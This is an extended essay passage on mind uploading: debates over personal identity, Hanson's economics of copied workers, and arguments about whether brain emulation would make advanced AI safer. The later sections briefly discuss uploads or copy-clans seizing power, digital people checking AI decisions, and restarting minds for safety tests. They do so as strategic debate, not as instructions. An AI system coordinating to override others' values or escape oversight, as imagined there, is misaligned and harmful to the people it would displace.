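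Chalmers uses the same kind of case to argue that Dave could survive. Surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so the person at the end should be Dave. Chalmers then shortens the procedure to hours, minutes and finally seconds. If Dave survives every version, it is hard to explain why he would die if his whole brain were replaced at once. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve identity. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but would hesitate to undergo it. He is confident only that gradual uploading is the safest kind. That is a problem for anyone hoping to upload, because Strout, Sandberg and Bostrom all expected destructive scanning to arrive first.

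Chalmers cites Strout's home page alongside the Roadmap in his first note, for "detailed discussion of potential uploading technology". The citation documents the site's influence on him, but he credits Parfit as the main influence on his treatment of identity.

Koene entered the debate in a 2016 paper written with Keith Wiley, a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* cites Strout's 1997 article on the website Sci-Fi Arizona in its opening sentence, as an introduction to the philosophy of mind uploading. Wiley and Koene argue against the belief that gradual replacement preserves a person while destructive scanning makes "just a copy", even if both produce the same artificial brain down to the last atom.

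Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement with scanning and copying through an imaginary third method. It begins like the nanoreplacement procedure on Strout's site, with tiny devices learning the neurons' behaviour, but then a master switch replaces all the neurons at once. This differs from scanning and copying mainly in distance, because the new brain appears inside the skull instead of across the room. But even a device right beside a neuron is tens of micrometres from it, so every method moves the brain's functions some distance. Wiley has calculated that over a whole brain these small moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If survival depended on distance, there would have to be a cutoff, or a range over which the upload was part old person and part new. Wiley and Koene can find no sensible reason for either.

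Wiley and Koene make the same argument about time. "Gradual" replacement would have to be fast to be practical. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million a second. Again they see no reason to think there is a speed at which the patient stops surviving. A critic might compare this to the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where no single removal seems to turn the heap into a non-heap, yet one grain is not a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, while whether slow and fast replacement differ is the point in dispute.

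Their reasoning makes it hard to argue that distance or speed matters, but it is less effective against a critic who cares about how the new brain came about. They rely heavily on the finished brains being physically the same, and argue that it is unnecessary to assume a difference nobody could detect in them. But Chalmers and his twin are physically the same too, and one can still tell them apart by tracing where each has been. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain, whereas after a scan someone builds the whole brain from data.

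Wiley and Koene accept that their argument shows only that people survive both methods or neither, but they urge readers to conclude that people survive both. Like Strout, they allow identity to come in degrees, so a man of 30 partly shares the identity of the boy he was at ten. But they separate survival from identity, which Strout does not. A man of 80 may share none of the boy's identity, yet the boy did not die along the way. Similarly, doctors say that a patient who has lost half her brain to surgery has survived, not half survived. This distinction fixes a weakness in Strout's account, which would otherwise imply that growing old is a slow death. For cases where the original brain remains, Wiley and Koene recommend a model in which one mind branches into several descendants, all with an equal claim to its past.

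### Books and paintings

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, objects to uploading on different grounds. As a child, Goldwater could not understand how a fax machine sent paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterwards. The machine sends information, which another machine prints on a different sheet. Uploading works the same way, so a person can be uploaded only if the person is the information and not the brain that stores it.

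Goldwater illustrates the difference with two artists. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be content if copies survive, because a novel is an abstract object that can exist in many copies at once. A painter whose canvas burns has lost the painting, however good the photographs are, because a painting is a single physical thing. According to Goldwater, the leading theories of personal identity, including the one from Locke that Strout took as his starting point, all treat people as more like paintings.

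Goldwater also rejects Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading. Goldwater argues that replacing a brain neuron by neuron produces a cyborg, not an upload, just as replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre is not the same as faxing it. The objection works well against replacement inside the skull, but Chalmers also describes a version in which radio links move the work of each neuron to a computer elsewhere. In the notes, Goldwater counts rebuilding something outside its original boundaries as copying. On that definition, Dave's survival of an uninterrupted, neuron-by-neuron procedure could depend on whether the chips are in his head or in another room.

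Goldwater, whose paper does not cite Strout, also finds it meaningless to ask how much identity an object passes on to its later self. Strout could answer that he was measuring how much two people's histories or traits overlap, which does vary by degree, rather than an amount of something a person has.

The best reply to the main objection is to accept its condition and say that people are like novels. Goldwater does not endorse this reply but defends it against two complaints. Parfit thought it would be inappropriate to love a person who was only a type, but people love symphonies, and not just particular performances of them. The philosopher Eric Olson objected that abstract objects never do anything. Goldwater suggests that the bodies they are in can act for them, much as a believer in souls can truthfully say "I can run fast". The view also fits Strout's account of divergence, since two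 editors who revise the same novel separately end up with two books that share a great deal of text.

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker takes a middle position that relies on the distinction between a type, such as a novel, and its tokens, the individual copies. He grants that uploading loses the token, the particular person who was scanned, but argues that it saves the type and that this may be worth the loss. Whether it is depends on what the patient wanted. Uploading satisfies someone who wanted their projects and character to continue, but it may not satisfy someone who simply wanted not to die.

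### Substrate-independent minds

Koene's goal is close to the one Goldwater says an uploader must have. According to Popular Science, he first studied physics because he thought he would need to rebuild people from patterns of individual atoms, but by the time he graduated he had decided that a digital brain would be enough. He later called the goal a substrate-independent mind, meaning a mind whose functions can run on more than one substrate, as a well-written program can run on different makes of computer. Carboncopies, the organisation Koene founded to promote such work, lists a talk in which he outlines whole brain emulation as a feasible way to achieve this.

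"Whole brain emulation" refers to a method, while "substrate-independent mind" refers to a result, which could also be reached through gradual replacement. A researcher can work on emulating a mouse without any view about whether the emulation would be the same mouse. Neither term specifies whether the person at the end is the one who began. Koene and Wiley address that question in a joint paper, where they say that minds are nonphysical and have no location, and that brains merely instantiate them. They add that this is at most a mild form of dualism. Moravec had noticed the same implication thirty years earlier.

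*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that this position conflicts with the reason people want to upload. On its account, they want to survive into a posthuman future because they think identity is something over and above their physical and psychological features, but they believe uploading would work because they think identity is just a pattern of such features. If it is just a pattern, the paper argues, following Parfit, then surviving matters less than they supposed. An uploader could reply that he cares about the pattern for its own sake, but he would then have to explain why his own pattern deserves more effort than anyone else's.

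Much of Carboncopies' documented work is collecting and publishing material. Its website gathers talks, books and articles on emulation. According to *Implications of the BPF small mammal brain preservation prize*, which lists some of them, Koene and Diana Deca edited a special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* on brain emulation in 2013. Carboncopies has also continued the debate about identity. Wiley (2019), then on its board, answers the objection that scanning and copying would break a person's stream of consciousness in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*. A later article on the site proposes "branching psychological identity" for patients who stay awake during a scan and keep their brains.

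### Koene, Strout and the 2014 book

Koene often gets credit for the field of whole brain emulation. The note on him in Blackford and Broderick (2014), *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection on uploads and machine minds, says that he "introduced" it, which need not mean that he coined the name, and gives no date for either. The phrase could plausibly have started on Strout's mailing list, the Mind Uploading Research Group, whose members argued about what to call the process. Koene took part in Strout's online discussions, but that does not show that he coined the phrase, or that he did so there. The name had not displaced its rivals by 2014, when Broderick wrote in the book's introduction that some people said "uploading", others "downloading", and a third group "whole brain emulation".

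The book has chapters by both men and by Chalmers, Walker, Sandberg and Hanson. Koene's chapter, "Feasible Mind Uploading", is about the engineering. Strout, by then a software consultant who developed AI for games, describes daily life after uploading in "Practical Implications of Mind Uploading" (2014). He expects that people will be able to change their appearance, live throughout the solar system and inhabit artificial realities of their own design. He calls these differences superficial, because people will still laugh, cry, strive for goals and look after their friends.

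He also expects them to travel at the speed of light. A physical body can't do that, so the traveller would have to be sent as a signal, and whoever arrived would be running on different hardware. Strout could call this travel only if he still believed, as he had in 1998, that the copy at the other end is the person who left. The chapter's abstract does not mention degrees of sameness, so it is not evidence that he still held that part of his theory.

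## Copied people: Hanson's economics and the debate on AI risk

Strout expected copied people to cause trouble at home. In *Should Duplication Be Permitted?* he imagined a busy person splitting in two to run errands. Both copies then come home to one spouse, who may have split as well, and they all fight over the house. Strout suggested considering a law that would ban multiple active copies but let people store backups in case of an accident. They might also keep duplicates in separate star systems, where the distance would prevent most quarrels unless someone discovered faster-than-light communication.

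The law would treat two people as the same if they shared any history. This is much cruder than Strout's graded account of identity, since two copies who had lived apart for 500 years would still be breaking the law. Legislators might want a crude rule anyway, because a court could hardly measure how different two copies had become. Strout called the issue difficult and asked for more discussion.

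Strout wrote about billions of uploads on his population page, and said they could move from one computer to another "just as we send email". He didn't discuss on either page how so many people would earn a living, or what would happen to wages if an employer could copy its best worker.

### Why copying would lower wages

Hanson (1994) worked through that question in *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy* seven months before the date on Strout's duplication page. After nine years of AI research, he thought that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. Copying a brain would require less understanding, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how it works, as long as she knows the language it is in. If uploads arrived before AI designed from scratch, he argued, human labour would still be valuable,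 and investors could make a lot of money by copying workers.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have all her training but not her possessions, job or spouse. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own brain and body and pay the money back. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until so many are competing for work that the wage has fallen to her minimum. Lawyers who need more than that lose their jobs, and copies of one woman may end up doing a large share of all contract law.

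An invented example shows how this could make the world richer and most lawyers poorer. Say 1,000 human lawyers earn $100 an hour. A copy costs $10 an hour to run, $4 for power and space and $6 for interest on its loan, and the upload wants another $2. She will keep agreeing to copies until the wage falls to $12. Suppose clients now buy 20 times as much legal work, from 20,000 copies. Total pay rises from $100,000 an hour to $240,000, and the lenders collect $120,000 of it, more than all the human lawyers used to earn. A lawyer who had invested in the lenders could retire in comfort, but one with only her salary would be in trouble. If cheaper computers then cut the cost of running a copy, the wage would fall again.

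The copies in this example are no better at law than the people they replace. When Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated the essay by email in 2006, Hanson complained that Hughes had missed this. His case rested mainly on how cheap uploads would be, and did not need them to outperform anyone.

Hanson thought the process would continue even though most people would refuse to live on so little, because the few willing uploads would have the most copies. Investors would also look for them, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Copies inherit values far more reliably than children do, so within a few rounds of copying most uploads would be people who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson also expected selection to favour people who don't mind deletion. If a copy ran out of money and lost its computer, they would see this as no worse than forgetting a party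 because they had been too drunk.

Hanson, like Strout, imagined billions of uploads in a small space, but he also worked out the numbers. He calculated that an upload could have a body 7 millimetres tall and a brain that ran about 260 times faster than a human's on 16 watts of power. These uploads would glow in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. Billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building.

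Hanson disagreed with Strout about the law. Without a world government, he argued, a ban would only delay uploads until some other country developed them, and people might still copy themselves in secret. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the change would be more sudden, and copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Hanson preferred to tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

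Strout knew Hanson's essay by June 21, 1995, when he converted it to HTML, according to a line at the foot of the page. There is no sign that either influenced the other before then. Hanson's references and acknowledgements include Merkle and Moravec but not Strout, and Strout's duplication page does not mention Hanson. They seem to have thought about copied people independently, with Strout considering the problems for families and courts and Hanson those for the labour market.

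### *The Age of Em* and its critics

Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". He pointed out that most people have little confidence that they would be better off once electronic workers had made their labour nearly worthless. He wanted a basic income and strong regulation to slow the change. Hanson replied that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that the only way to keep uploads' wages high would be to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing.

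He also asked who should receive the money. The much-copied uploads would be the poorest individuals, but their clans would be the richest in number of copies. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads but would cost far more to keep alive. This makes a tax hard to design, but it doesn't help the lawyer with no savings. Hanson advised her to diversify before the change came, for example by selling a share of her future wages.

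In 2016 Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, published *The Age of Em*, a book that expands the scenario. An em is a working emulation of a human brain. Hanson assumes that ems arrive within about a century, before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems stay recognisably human, and that competition is strong and regulation weak.

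Hanson derived from these assumptions an economy that doubles every few weeks. Most ems are copies of a few hundred of the most productive humans. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain and spends most of its time working for wages near subsistence. Many are copies who do one task and then end, or retire to a slower and cheaper life. Humans live off their investments. The era might last only a year or two for humans, which would be a thousand years or more for a typical em.

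Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose standard reaction to Hanson's research is "No way! Impossible!" and then years of thinking about it. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that Hanson's book inspired much of his essay, but he found it overly specific in many places and did not expect a real world of uploads to have much in common with it. Hanson had told Hughes that he wanted to paint as realistic a picture as possible, whether or not it was attractive, but each detail he added was another chance to be wrong.

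Another objection is that uploads might not stay human for long. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) suggested that people made of code might easily rewrite themselves and link their minds with other uploads and AIs. Hanson had allowed for this in 1994. He thought the brain was too complicated for anyone to modify much at first. Once people could do so, or human-level AI arrived at competitive prices, he thought the upload era would be over and he could predict little about what came next.

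Hanson's argument also depends on copies being cheap, and the first ones would not be. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $40,000 an hour. Since it could run at up to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, while a senior professional charges about $200. Computing would have to become at least 40 times cheaper before anyone lost a job to an em.

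### Whether emulation would make AI safer

In 1994, Hanson considered whether uploads might take over by force. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people in the night. Short people could do it if they coordinated, but they don't, because they have tall friends and because another group, such as blond people, might be killed next. He concluded that the way to keep the peace was to let uploads live and work among everyone else.

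This comparison works only if the potential rebels find it hard to coordinate, and copies of one person might not. Hanson had debated emulation in 2008 with Carl Shulman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in blog posts later collected as a book. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be very capable and could override everyone else's values, but it might also help solve problems that require worldwide cooperation. Hanson had also foreseen loyal families of copies, as well as families that fought constantly. But in *Shulman On Superorgs* he treated the paper as a supporting argument for a view he had disputed, that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

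Shulman was also exploring a more hopeful possibility with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They asked whether emulations could help people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, without losing control of it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon described emulations as a "relatively known quantity" that would share human values. Emulated researchers would also have more time to make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and ran its researchers a thousand times faster than normal, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time.

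Salamon did not think emulation would be a stable end point, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. She also thought emulation would be easy to abuse. An employer could save a copy of a worker at a moment of peak productivity and restart it whenever the worker's mood changed, and a government could use the same method to keep its citizens' goals fixed. But restarting a person from the same saved state, which is impossible with biological humans, would also let others test how that person behaves.

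She mainly doubted that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of how neurons compute, and progress in any of these could also help someone build an AI that doesn't copy anyone's values. Such an AI would need only some of the brain's methods, rather than nearly all of them as an emulation would.

People who worked on AI risk seem to have changed their views with this argument. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. A workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit reached the collective best guess that humanity should not accelerate emulation. Forum users quoted its report in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The tie-breaking consideration was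 that work on emulation would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner. The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 percent if AI designed from scratch came first.

These two results are compatible, because someone can think a world with emulations would be safer and still think that trying to reach it is a bad bet. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it collected the experts' opinions. One forum user also objected to Salamon's 4,000 years, arguing that if emulations speed up research on safe AI, they speed up research on unsafe AI too, unless the people who care about safety control most of the emulations.

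Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a much larger audience. The online guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises the book's treatment of emulation and AI as two routes to superintelligence. Bostrom thought that having emulations first would probably make the later step to AI less dangerous, but that people would then have to survive two transitions instead of one. As an invented example, if AI alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and having emulations first cuts this to 12 percent but adds a 10 percent risk of its own, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.88), or about 21 percent, slightly higher than with AI alone. Bostrom found it very unclear which route was safer overall.

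In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg leaned the other way from the 2011 workshop. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had given a similar argument against delay twenty years earlier. They also thought, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, since more emulations would then exist at the start.

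They thought much depended on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and open research makes it safer. If processors are easy to steal, emulation could destabilise world politics, and openness might make matters worse. Hanson had worried that the same weakness would harm the uploads themselves, since pirates who stole one copy of a person might make millions more and force them to work as slaves.

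### Digital people after AI

Karnofsky, who had spent years directing philanthropic money towards reducing the risks of AI, wrote about "digital people" in 2021. He meant people simulated in virtual environments, who might or might not be uploads. Hanson had written about what happens if uploads arrive before AI, whereas Karnofsky thought advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people.

Karnofsky was especially concerned about who would control the environment. Whoever ran the computer could prevent hunger, disease and violence among the people living in it, or could have almost unlimited power over them. A ruler could program the environment to return to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose office. Nobody inside would die of old age, so such a regime might last for a very long time. The environment could also be programmed to protect people's rights permanently. Karnofsky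 concluded that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its early years might irreversibly decide which.

The forum post *Digital people could make AI safer* argued for trying to develop digital people before human-level AI. A company could afford to have digital people check an AI's decisions far more often than biological ones. A society used to digital criminals would guard its computers better, and there would be less reason to build AI if digital people could do the work. One commenter replied that the attempt was so unlikely to succeed that it would mainly advance AI. Another worried that sadists could run many copies of a mind in extreme suffering, and that errors in emulation might make digital people less trustworthy than biological ones.

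The rapid progress of AI made some researchers more interested in emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting that Sandberg and Allison Duettmann chaired in Oxford in May 2023. David Dalrymple presented a ten-year plan for uploading there. It relied on expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see fine detail, and on fluorescent antibodies to mark the receptors at synapses. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about the plan, reports his view that it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The attraction was that uploads of people trying to make AI safe could run faster, so those people would not have to become cleverer. One participant estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that proteins in the neurons' membranes would block the plan.

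Highly capable AI has since arrived, and nobody has emulated a human. The 2026 memo quotes an optimistic guess that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. So emulation can no longer be the first route to powerful AI. The main argument against emulation has also become weaker, because companies built capable AI without copying a brain. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring more advanced AI forward by only about a day.

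Supporters can still hope that AI will help build emulations, and that these will then help people control even more powerful AI. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, building them would take about six months if everything went well, and more realistically over a year. Chemists would still have to prepare the tissue, and neurons in the laboratory would need months to mature. The emulations would also be much slower than Salamon had assumed. At five times human speed, emulated researchers would get 20 years of thinking time from a four-year lead, instead of 4,000.

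Emulated people might not be trustworthy either. Common drugs can change someone's memory and emotions, so small errors in modelling how neurons change could produce a person who was, in effect, "drunk or insane". Researchers who only want to study human values can already use language models, which contain a rich picture of those values, or question living people without slicing their brains.

What remains is the possibility of a worldwide moratorium on more powerful AI, during which researchers would have time to make emulations and use them. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle, and a 10 percent chance that international politics would then permit a moratorium, which makes 1 percent for both. Extra funding matters only if it delivers emulations just before the moratorium collapses. If h is the rate of collapse per month, T the number of months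 needed to build emulations and Δ the number of months saved, the chance that the extra funding makes the difference is roughly:

hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T. The memo assumes that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9 percent, and uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. If having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1, or three in a million.

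Several of these inputs are little more than guesses. If both 10 percent figures were 30 percent, the benefit would be nine times larger. The memo also leaves out the moral status of emulations, which would affect how anyone could use them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict directly for emulations, because a safety test could involve restarting a mind repeatedly until it behaves predictably, and few people would agree to undergo that.
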